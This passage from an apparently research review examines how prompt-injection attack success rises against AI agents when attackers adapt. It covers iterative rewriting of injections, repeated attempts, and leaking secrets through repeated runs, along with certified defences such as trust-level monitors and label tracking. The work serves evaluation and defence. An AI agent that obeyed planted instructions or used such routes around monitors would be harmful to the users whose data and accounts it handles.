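Dhouib and colleagues also argue for a "static" threat model, but by "static" they mean that the attacker chooses injections independently of the defended model. Their defence trains a copy of a language model to give the same predictions, with and without an injection, as the original model gives without one. On AgentDojo, this reduced Gemma's attack success rate from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent and lowered its performance on tasks without attacks by only one percentage point. They claim robustness only to static attacks, and treat robustness to an attacker who queries the model repeatedly and tunes the injection to it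 as a separate, open question.

The two static adversaries differ greatly in strength. The fixed adversary of robust reinforcement learning knows the policy, while the attacker Dhouib and colleagues assume doesn't know the target, so their test corresponds to a tested list. Arguing that conditions stay fixed during an episode therefore doesn't justify testing with attacks that ignore the defence.

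Damianakis and Psounis argue that robustness must be measured against attackers who adapt to the target, an approach we call defence-aware search. A model must withstand every technique because an attacker needs only one that works, and results on a fixed list of attacks increasingly reflect how old its templates are. They acknowledge that their own tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker rarely knows the user's exact task and risks detection with every failed attempt. Their success rates therefore don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

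Much of this disagreement disappears once evaluators specify what they are claiming. They can use a fixed list of attacks to show that a defence stops attacks already in circulation, or to compare two models on the same attacks. Results from a fixed list cannot support the claim that a publicly available model is secure, because anyone with access can search for an attack that works on it.

A search that finds no attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Dhouib and colleagues tried to attack their defended models with PISmith, a program that optimises injections by reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so it did not separate better attempts from worse ones and the program could not learn. They did not report these runs as evidence of robustness, reasoning that a failed optimisation does not show that no attack exists.

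A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of robustness when the search is more likely to find an attack that exists. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a working attack exists. A failed search lowers that estimate to 47 per cent if the search would find such an attack 10 per cent of the time, and to 9 per cent if it would find one 90 per cent of the time. The evaluator can roughly estimate this detection rate by running the search on a similar model with known weaknesses.

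The target model may also be unable to do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by giving the attacker's goal to the model directly, as if it were the user's request, and counting the scenarios in which the model achieved it at least once in 50 runs. If the model can't achieve the goal even when asked directly, a failed injection isn't evidence that it resists injections.

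## How far do results fall when the attacker adapts?

Attack success rates usually rise steeply when attackers can revise their attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and coauthors, adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of twelve defences, although the originally reported rates for the majority of the twelve were near zero.

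Attack success can rise for three reasons when the attacker adapts. The attacker may have searched better and found a more effective text, had more tries when only one had to succeed, or reacted to the agent during the episode. A better search shows that the static test missed the worst fixed environment, and more tries change what the test counts as a success. Only reacting during the episode bears on whether an adaptive adversary can do more harm than the worst fixed environment. If better search and more tries explain the whole rise, the two could still do equal harm.

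### What more tries can explain

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured one of the largest rises in attack success. They collected prompt injections, most from live websites that a deployed browsing agent had visited, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks on pages containing them. Each agent first faced the original injection. If that failed, language models read the record of the run, rewrote the injection and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total. Every attempt started from the same saved state, so the agent remembered nothing of the earlier ones.

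The third column of this table gives the calculated chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and each succeeds at the rate in the second column.

| Agent | Original text, one attempt | Calculated for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
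| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

If an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who submits the same text 64 times will succeed at least once about 73 per cent of the time. An evaluator who sees the success rate rise from 2 to 73 per cent might wrongly attribute the rise to the attacker's cleverness.

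That calculation assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. If the text instead always works on 2 per cent of the tasks and never on the others, the average success rate is 2 per cent after either one attempt or 64, because more attempts don't help on tasks where the text never works. Real tasks are probably between these extremes, so repetition alone could produce any rate from 2 to 73 per cent.

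The calculated figure is therefore a ceiling, the highest success rate that repeating the original text could achieve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the observed 30.66 per cent is below the ceiling, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewriting the text helped. The observed rates for GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 are far above theirs. Allowing for sampling error in the first-attempt rates raises these three ceilings to about 56 per cent at most, still below all three observed rates. The rewritten texts must have worked better than the originals against these three agents.

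For the other three agents, the ceiling after 64 attempts is already 85 per cent or more, so there is little room to see whether rewriting helped. Rewriting clearly helped against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite too, because the observed rate after eight attempts was 78.91 per cent, while repeating the original text could have achieved only about 28 per cent.

Other results from Chen and colleagues confirm that some tasks were easier to attack than others. The attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those it also succeeded against all six other agents. If each agent's vulnerability had been independent of the others', the attacker would have succeeded against all seven on only about 127 tasks. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 40.57 per cent of the tasks that required only an answer, but made the change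 the attacker wanted in only 7.90 per cent of those that required changing something in an application.

The number of tries also affects how useful a defence appears. Chen and colleagues protected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector that replaced suspicious pages with a notice, then repeated the search:

| Attempts allowed | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
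| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The detector blocked 94.53 per cent of the pages with original injections and cut the attacker's success rate by about two-thirds on the first attempt. After 64 attempts, it cut the rate by only a tenth. Almost all successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that the detector had classified as safe. The detector may still be useful if failed attempts use a lot of the attacker's resources or lead the operator to block the attacker, but a one-attempt test overstates its value against a persistent attacker.

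An evaluator could separate the effect of searching for better text from the effect of repeated attempts by running the original text 64 times on every task. Any success beyond that rate would come from rewriting. Even then, the share credited to rewriting depends on whether it is counted before or after repetition. If rewriting raises the success rate per attempt from 2 to 10 per cent on every task, it adds 8 percentage points with one attempt. With 64 attempts it adds 27, because the original text already succeeds 73 per cent of the time and the rewritten text nearly always does. Reporting the best text's one-attempt success rate alongside the total after many attempts is therefore clearer than assigning each cause a share of the rise.

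### A better search with the same number of tries

Some results in Damianakis and Psounis do hold the number of tries constant. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard template succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios, and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in 42.6 per cent. Each had one try, so the difference must come from the content of the attacks. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker had made many tries in training, but those came before the test, on a related benchmark and against other models.

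Two versions of AutoPI differed just as widely with an equal budget. One repeatedly rewrote the standard template, while the other worked through the catalogue of techniques and then revised its failed attempts. After 529 attempts per scenario, the first had succeeded in 67.0 per cent of scenarios and the second in 42.9 per cent. The first reached 68.2 per cent with its full budget of 601 attempts. An evaluator who ran only the second would have underestimated the model's vulnerability by at least 24 percentage points.

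Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which covers models from 2025, allows no repeated tries in the final test. A program first tunes one attack text on a set of invented conversations. The evaluators then insert that text, unchanged, into other conversations with different private information and count how often it makes the model leak that information. A high score therefore means that the search found a single attack that works across many conversations.

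The evaluators first reused attack texts that they had tuned against Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts, these succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18 per cent against Gemini 2.5, whose training had included examples of such attacks. When the evaluators searched again against Gemini 2.5, the best text succeeded in 94.6 per cent of conversations in a calendar scenario and 53.6 per cent in an email scenario. The report acknowledges that replaying the old attacks alone would have made Gemini 2.5 seem more robust than it was. The old texts were tested on a wider range of tools and data, so the difference between 18 and 94.6 per cent does not exactly measure the effect of searching again.

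The search method made an even larger difference within the calendar scenario. Against the same model, one method found a text that succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, another reached 59.6 per cent, and a third found nothing that worked. The third method had reached 98.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0, so an evaluator who relied on it might have concluded that Google had solved the problem.

Tuning an attack against a defence does not always make it more effective. Google's evaluators tried three search methods against each of eight defences, and compared attack text tuned against the defended model with text tuned against an undefended one. In eight of the 24 combinations, the text tuned against the undefended model did better. An attacker who knows the defence could have used that text too, so in these eight cases the search against the defended model must have missed a better attack. The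 evaluators suspect that some defences gave the search program poor feedback without making the model any safer. An evaluator can guard against this by testing both kinds of text and reporting the higher success rate.

The same problem affects some reassuring results in AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B, unchanged, against three systems that restrict what an agent may do. On 351 scenarios, the attacks succeeded between 2.6 and 8.3 per cent of the time. Damianakis and Psounis treat these rates as lower bounds on what a new search could achieve, because the attacks had not been tuned against the three systems.

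A static test can also favour the wrong defence. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to behave the same with and without an attack in its input. One method trains the model to produce the same output in both cases, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input. They tested both on GPT-OSS-20B:

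| Training method | Fixed attacks | Attacker trained against the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Match the outputs | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Match the activations | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Matching outputs looks much safer against fixed attacks, but matching activations does better against the trained attacker. The two columns come from different benchmarks, one of classification tasks and the other of general instructions, so the kind of task may also have contributed to the reversal. On another model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, both training methods reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither protected the model against a trained attacker. All of Shah and colleagues' prompt-injection tests were single exchanges, so the attacker could not react partway through.

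Adaptive search does not always raise the success rate by much. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The standard template succeeded in four of them, and AutoPI succeeded in six after more than 500 attempts per scenario. None of the other three adaptive attackers did better. Claude Haiku 5.5 may be much harder to attack than the other models, but stronger attackers might also have succeeded more often. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, while Chen and colleagues used larger commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7. With only 97 scenarios, even AutoPI's true average success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent.

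### When the two tests use different cases

Evaluators need to run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases to attribute a rise in attack success to adaptation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with six adaptive ones on AgentDojo, testing an undefended model and seven defences. It recorded the success rates of the most effective fixed attack and the most effective adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive attacks.

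He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take far more resources to run. They chose the 40 separately for each model and describe them as a vulnerable subset. If those cases were easier to attack, average attack success would have risen even without adaptation.

Selection alone could account for the whole rise. Suppose half of the 420 cases resist every fixed attack, and fixed attacks succeed in 43.4 per cent of the other half. The overall rate is then 21.7 per cent, as observed. Running the same fixed attacks on 40 cases from the vulnerable half would give about 43.4 per cent, which is higher than the adaptive result. Testing this explanation requires the fixed attacks' success rate on the 40 cases used in the adaptive test, which is missing.

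The smaller sample creates a second problem. He and colleagues report only the most effective attack against each defence, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, especially when each is based on few cases. If six attacks all had a true success rate of 30 per cent and their results varied independently, the best would score about 39 per cent on average in a test with 40 cases, but about 33 per cent with 420. Each result is also imprecise. Some defences with low static rates reached 50 per cent under adaptive attack, and if that means 20 successes in 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent.

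Despite these problems, the fixed attacks did miss weaknesses. A defence that fails in half of 40 cases has serious weaknesses, however the evaluator chose the cases. But the rise of 20.1 percentage points doesn't reliably estimate how much adaptation adds in general. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure gave a rise of 11.5 points.

The comparison is fairer when every defence faces the same small set of hard cases. The defence from He and colleagues is trained to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks, each run on 40 cases, succeeded against it in an average of 2.92 per cent of cases on one model and 3.75 per cent on the other, or seven and nine of the 240 tests on each model. The cases were selected because they were vulnerable, which puts the defence at a disadvantage and makes its low rates more impressive. The rates don't measure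 how it would fare against attacks that the six search methods could not find.

### An attacker that reacts to an agent without memory

In all the experiments so far, the attacker fixed the text before each run. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead uses language-model attackers that choose each new message based on the defender's earlier responses, for up to 15 rounds. In 21 scenarios, the attackers succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time on the first turn and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent of the time within 15 rounds.

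The defenders have no memory and treat every message as a new interaction. If one harmful response is enough for the attacker to succeed, such a defender is a stationary policy, and the attacker's best plan is to repeat the most effective message. Reading earlier responses helps the attacker find that message but does not make the defender more vulnerable. The 15 rounds are therefore 15 separate trials for the defender, and they measure defence-aware search by the attacker rather than reaction.

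The equality between fixed and adaptive adversaries therefore holds in this benchmark by design, so even a rise from 0 to 100 per cent would not contradict it.

The number of tries could explain much of the rise. If each of the 15 rounds independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker wins at least once in 14 per cent of conversations. A first-round rate of 1.4 per cent would give 19 per cent. Jain and colleagues collected 945 conversations between three attackers and three defenders, or 315 for each defender, so a rate of 1 per cent is only about three successes, and the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. These figures do not rule out the possibility that the attackers gained nothing from reading the responses.

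Vulnerability also varied widely between scenarios. With 15 conversations per defender in each scenario, the overall rate of 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to about 26 successes. Nine of these came from a single scenario, in which attackers succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Repeated attempts could therefore achieve less than if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

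Jain and colleagues also found that three attackers together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. This suggests that a single attacker misses many working attacks. But three attackers have three times as many conversations, so the best attacker alone would probably have produced some of the increase if it had continued.

The following table shows which of the three causes could have contributed to each rise.

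| Experiment | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Better search | More tries | Reaction to an agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, seven agents | 0.49–4.00% | 30.66–95.41% | Yes | Up to 64 | No |
| Damianakis and Psounis, Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 68.2% | Yes | Up to 601 | No |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 | 18% | Up to 94.6% | Yes | Only while tuning | No |
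| Shah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 4.4% and 29.6% | 57.4% and 37.0% | Yes | During training | No |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jain and colleagues, three defenders | 0–1% | 8.3–19.0% | Yes | Up to 15 | No |

The last column is the same throughout, so none of these experiments measures how much more harm, if any, an attacker who reacts can do than the best fixed attack. They do show that fixed lists are often much weaker than the worst fixed environment. An evaluator could therefore correct much of the error in static tests by searching harder for that environment, without simulating an attacker who reacts.

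### An experiment that would isolate reaction

To measure how far results fall when the attacker adapts, an evaluator needs an agent that remembers the conversation and two attackers that differ only in whether they can react to the agent's responses. Suppose each attacker can send ten messages per episode. One writes all ten before the episode begins, while the other reads each response before writing the next message. Both use the same language model, pursue the same goals on the same tasks, and get the same number of practice episodes. Both can also study the full transcripts of their practice episodes, so that the attacker that writes its messages in advance has just as much information about the agent.

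After practice, one attacker commits to its best fixed script and the other to its best set of instructions for reacting. The evaluator then runs both in new episodes and compares their success rates. The new episodes matter because an attacker that tries many approaches will find some that succeeded by luck. Each attacker also gets only one attempt per task, so repeated tries don't affect the result.

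The comparison still depends on how well each attacker searched. Writing a script that works whatever the agent says may be harder than holding a conversation, so the scripted attacker may fall further short of its best possible attack. In that case, the experiment would overstate how much an attacker gains by reacting to the agent.

Repeating the experiment with the same agent, but clearing its memory after every message, would help to show how much of the attacker's lead comes from reacting to the agent. If the attacker needs only one harmful response, reacting cannot beat the best script against an agent without memory, so any lead in that case must come from search or chance. Suppose the reacting attacker leads by 25 percentage points when the agent has memory and by 10 when it does not. This would suggest that about 15 points come from reacting, although finding a good script may not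 be equally hard in both cases.

Evaluators who already have transcripts of reacting attackers could run a test that takes less work. For each task, they would replay the attacker's messages from a successful episode, in order, to a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent's responses had not influenced the attacker's choices, the replays should succeed at least as often as the reacting attacker did on that task, because selecting successful episodes favours more effective messages. A clearly lower success rate would show that adjusting to the responses had helped the attacker. The drop could overstate the advantage of reacting over the best possible script, because a script better than the replayed one might exist.

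The number of episodes needed to detect an effect of adaptation depends on the size of that effect. If scripted attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 40 per cent, about 80 episodes of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates are 8 and 12 per cent, almost 900 episodes of each are needed. A benchmark with 40 cases could therefore miss even a large effect, and one with several hundred could miss a modest one.

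## Which guarantees hold against an adversary that reacts?

The theorem provides a certificate only if the policy is stationary, the uncertainty set is rectangular and the evaluator has found the worst fixed environment. Researchers have also obtained certificates against reacting attackers by adding noise to what a policy observes, by calculating limits on what could happen in an episode, and by building systems in which untrusted text cannot cause certain actions.

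### Adding noise to observations

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who tampers with what a policy observes, such as the pixels of a video game. At each step t, the attacker adds a disturbance εₜ to the observation, and may choose it after seeing everything that has happened so far. All the disturbances in an episode share one budget B:

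√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where ‖εₜ‖ is the size of the disturbance at step t. The defence, *policy smoothing*, then adds random noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Similar noise already protected image classifiers, which receive one input at a time. The possible noisy versions of an image form a round cloud centred on that image. An attack moves the centre by at most B and leaves the shape unchanged. If B is small compared with σ, the clouds with and without the attack overlap so much that the attack can rarely change the classifier's answer.

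This argument fails in an episode because the attacker can learn about earlier noise from the policy's actions. Suppose the first action reveals whether the first noise term was positive or negative. The attacker can then push the second observation up in one case and down in the other. In a plot of the pairs of noisy observations, half of the points move up and the other half move down. The attacked distribution isn't a shifted copy of the original, so the formula for single inputs doesn't apply.

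Kumar and colleagues repair the argument by working backwards from the end of the episode. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing disturbances at random, because at least one of the options must be as harmful as their average. They then fix everything that happened before the last two disturbances, so that the remaining noise again has its ordinary distribution with the centre moved a fixed distance. The worst-case probability depends only on that distance, so it stays the same when the last disturbance's share of the budget moves to the step before. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, when the attacker has nothing to react to.

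The guarantee that follows is

probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here p is the probability that the policy reaches a chosen reward threshold with the noise but without an attacker. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74. A policy that reaches the threshold in 95 per cent of episodes without an attacker therefore reaches it in at least 74 per cent of episodes with one, however the attacker reacts.

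| Success without an attacker | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the observations harder to use, which lowers p.

No bound that depends only on p, B and σ can be better. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the policy takes the rewarded action only if one noisy number is below a cut-off. An attacker who uses the whole budget to raise that number reduces the success rate to exactly the bound. A one-step game gives the attacker no chance to react, so a certificate based only on p, B and σ could not be higher even if it covered only attackers who cannot react.

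Reacting can still help an attacker against a particular policy. Suppose one step of a ten-step game, picked at random, decides the outcome, and the policy applies the same cut-off rule whichever step it is, succeeding 95 per cent of the time without an attack. With B = σ, an attacker who sees the deciding step arrive can use the whole budget on it and reduce the success rate to 74 per cent. An attacker who must choose all ten disturbances in advance does best by spreading the budget evenly, which leaves the success rate at 91 per cent.

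The attacker's choices are linked because using more of the shared budget at one step leaves less for the others. The limits on deviations in *k-rectangular* sets link choices in the same way. This makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular, but the smoothing bound doesn't require rectangularity. It doesn't require a stationary policy either, since the proof allows both the policy's actions and the environment's responses to depend on the whole history.

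To estimate p, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with noise and no attacker. On a pole-balancing task and a one-round version of the video game Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under attack. But the number of episodes limits what this method can certify. Even if all 10,000 had succeeded, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that p was at least 0.9997, so the guarantee would fall below one half once B exceeded about 3.4σ.

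The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The bound assumes that one disturbance can ruin everything that follows, but a disturbance in one round of Pong has little effect on the next. Suppose a game has 25 independent rounds, and the policy wins each with probability 0.95 without interference. An attacker with a total budget of 2.5σ can use 0.5σ in every round, because the squares of the 25 disturbances add up to the square of the budget. The policy will still win at least 87 per cent of the rounds. But the bound for each round has to allow for an attacker who uses the full 2.5σ in that round, so it guarantees only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

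Policy smoothing does not transfer directly to language-model agents. Its budget limits the size of numerical changes, but an attacker who controls a web page can replace all of the text. A developer could add noise to the model's word embeddings, but the guarantee would apply only if the planted text's embeddings stayed close to the original's, and an attacker has no reason to keep them close.

### Bounding every outcome

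Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, present a method called CAROL. It covers an attacker who may change each number the policy observes by up to ε at every step, with no limit on the total. The method learns a model of the environment from experience, then uses it to track ranges of possible values instead of single values:

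1. Widen each observed number by ε in both directions.
2. Calculate the range of actions the policy could take on any observation in that range.
3. Use the model to calculate the range of rewards and next states, and widen it by the model's estimated error.
4. Repeat from the new range of states until the episode ends, adding up the lowest possible rewards.

The method averages the result over many starting states and samples of random noise. It also trains the policy to keep this lower bound close to the policy's reward without an attacker.

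Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri illustrate the calculation with a two-step episode. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the number it observes, and both the reward and the next state equal the state plus the action. The attacker can change each observation by up to 0.5. Leaving out random noise that averages zero, the values are:

| Quantity | No attacker | Any attacker |
|---|---|---|
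| First observation and action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second observation and action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Total reward | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The certified return is 4. Formally, the attacker follows a fixed rule that assigns a false observation to each state. The bound also holds for an attacker that reacts, because the ranges include every disturbance it could choose at each step. It would hold even if the attacker knew all the random noise in advance, because the method finds the lowest reward for each noise sample before averaging.

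The bound is exact in this example, but ranges can also be far too wide. Suppose the policy steers the state toward 0 by setting the action to minus the observation, and the next state is again the state plus the action. The true state cancels out, so with disturbances of up to 0.5 the next state is always within 0.5 of 0. A calculation with separate ranges for the state and the action loses this cancellation because it allows a high state to occur with a high action. The policy never combines the two, so the error is much like that of a rectangular hull, which allows combinations that no real environment contains. Starting from exactly 0, the calculated range is ±0.5 after one step, ±1.5 after two and ±511.5 after ten.

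CAROL uses a tighter calculation to evaluate finished policies, but its certificates still weaken as episodes get longer. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri trained policies for four simulated robots against disturbances of 0.05 or 0.075, and in their main results certified them against disturbances of 1/255, at least 12 times smaller. Even at that size, they could not give a good certificate for a four-legged robot over 10 steps or a two-legged running robot over 20, although full episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

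Under an actual attack with the larger disturbances, the four-legged robot's policy scored an average of 5,362, compared with 406 for the same learning method without CAROL. The training clearly helped, but a test against one attack does not certify the policy's performance.

The guarantee also depends on the learned model. If the model's error exceeds its stated limit with probability d at each step, the true worst-case return over T steps is at least

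calculated bound − sampling error − [1 − (1 − d)ᵀ] × C

with a chosen level of confidence. C is a constant that grows with the length of the episode. In the experiments d was 0.1, so the factor in brackets is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. The published scores are the calculated bounds before these subtractions. The error limit must also hold in every state, including states that appear only under attack, and data from ordinary episodes may contain few of those.

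For a language-model agent, the learned model would have to predict how websites and people would respond to anything the agent did. The evaluator would also need to know everything the agent might do after reading any text an attacker could write, which may well include every action available to it. Designers can instead assume that the agent might take any available action, and restrict what happens when it attempts something harmful.

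### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives each input a trust level based only on how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Information derived from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them. A *monitor*, ordinary software outside the language model, chooses the operation and allows an external action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough trust level.

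The guarantee is that no untrusted input can change the operation or authorise an action. Shkolnikov proves it by checking all 8,729 combinations of trust levels for up to a certain number of inputs, then showing that adding more inputs cannot raise the level. The guarantee holds against attackers who react, search without limit or even trained the language model themselves, because nothing the model writes affects the monitor's decision. It doesn't require a stationary policy or a rectangular set. It assumes that the operator is honest, that every input is labelled correctly, and that nobody has compromised the monitor or the software that carries out actions.

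Shkolnikov tested the design with a language model that could revise its attacks, with a budget of 10 in each of 30 scenarios per type of attacker. None of the 12 attempts to cause an unauthorised action succeeded. That result alone is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent, so the assurance comes from the proof.

The guarantee does not cover the text the model generates. Other stages try to remove planted instructions from documents and tell the model which sources to trust, but their protection is unproven. The protected model resisted 94 per cent of fixed attacks on its text. It resisted adaptive attackers in 87 per cent of scenarios, whether the attacker knew the defence in detail or saw only its outputs. In one failure in the fixed test, the model wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

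The protected model completed 73 per cent of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 77 per cent for the unprotected model, a difference of about one task. These tasks asked only for text, so they don't show how much the protection reduces performance when an agent must decide how to act from what it reads. The design also needs up to four calls to the model instead of one. Shkolnikov tested it himself, on one model, and invites others to attack it.

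Untrusted text can also supply data for an action that a trusted source has authorised. If a user tells the agent to pay an invoice, the proof covers who ordered the payment, but not whether the account number is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents that tracks the data as well. Every value carries labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from it inherits them. A payment tool can then refuse an account number that came from an email, unless the programmer has explicitly approved its use.

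Garby and colleagues prove that labelled information can influence only results that carry that label, except by affecting whether the program finishes. One version of the theorem holds when the attacker chooses all untrusted inputs. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, an agent written in the language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The theorem doesn't necessarily rule out those two, because it covers how labels spread, not whether a programmer's rules forbid every harmful action. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL with its security rules turned off. CaMeL is an earlier design that separates planning from reading untrusted data, and turning its rules on halved its usefulness.

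Garby and colleagues also describe how an attacker could exploit repeated runs of CaMeL. The system tracks secrets within a run, but it doesn't track the ordinary loop that starts another run after a failure. An attacker who learns whether the security rules blocked a run can infer one yes-or-no fact about a secret. One such fact may be tolerable, but 20 are enough to identify a six-digit code. A guarantee for a single run may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can trigger many.

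A third design comes with a machine-checked proof that covers only some kinds of reaction. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers agents that write their whole plan from the user's request before reading any untrusted text. When the agent first reads such text, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use. If an email tells the agent to open a web address containing the user's account number, the agent may try, but the monitor blocks the request.

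Dongol proves that planted instructions cannot make this agent leak anything it could not leak while ignoring them all. The attacker may write any text and choose which instructions the model obeys, as long as each one triggers a single tool call. The attacker may also choose when the model obeys, but must set that schedule in advance. The proof does not cover a model that decides when to obey after seeing a secret or the monitor's response. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the agent's query, such as an attacker-run search engine.

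Whether a guarantee holds also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact wording of one reply, and a planted instruction tells the agent to send a private value instead. The monitor allows this only if the value is identical to the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, because the same reply arrives either way. If the attacker can also time the messages, a reply that arrives one step early reveals that the private value matches the approved reply.

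These restrictions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that most cannot support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task, and that 33 add computation. Other drawbacks are milder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that agents needed a full description of every tool's output format because they must write the code that processes an output before seeing it. It describes this as a modest, one-time burden on developers.

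### Strong guarantees for narrow properties

A system can satisfy a strong guarantee and still be useless or unsafe in other ways. Dongol points out that a monitor passes his test even if it refuses every request, because the test compares the agent with a version of itself under the same monitor. He says designers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

An agent can also meet the basic definition of security and still have a serious leak. Suppose an agent's normal job includes telling anyone who guesses a secret code whether the guess is right, and a planted instruction makes it send the code itself. The agent still meets the definition, because for any two possible codes, some guess would have told them apart even without the planted instruction. But finding a six-digit code by guessing could take up to a million tries. Dongol notes that ruling this out requires a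 stricter comparison, in which the attacker's inputs to the version of the agent that obeys only the user cannot depend on the secret.

Shkolnikov answers the criticism that his guarantee is narrow by arguing that limiting an agent's actions also limits what a successful attack can achieve. A planted instruction may spoil an answer, but it cannot make the agent send a message or move money, and he presents the monitor as one layer of protection among several. This argument is good when the harm requires the agent to act, but weaker when a person relies on the answer. For example, if an attacker plants a false account number for a supplier and the user copies it from the answer into a payment form, the attacker gets the money without the agent taking any unauthorised action. In Shkolnikov's tests with planted false facts, the protected model kept the fact out of its answer in 82 per cent of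 cases and the unprotected model in 67 per cent, but the samples were too small to distinguish this difference from chance.
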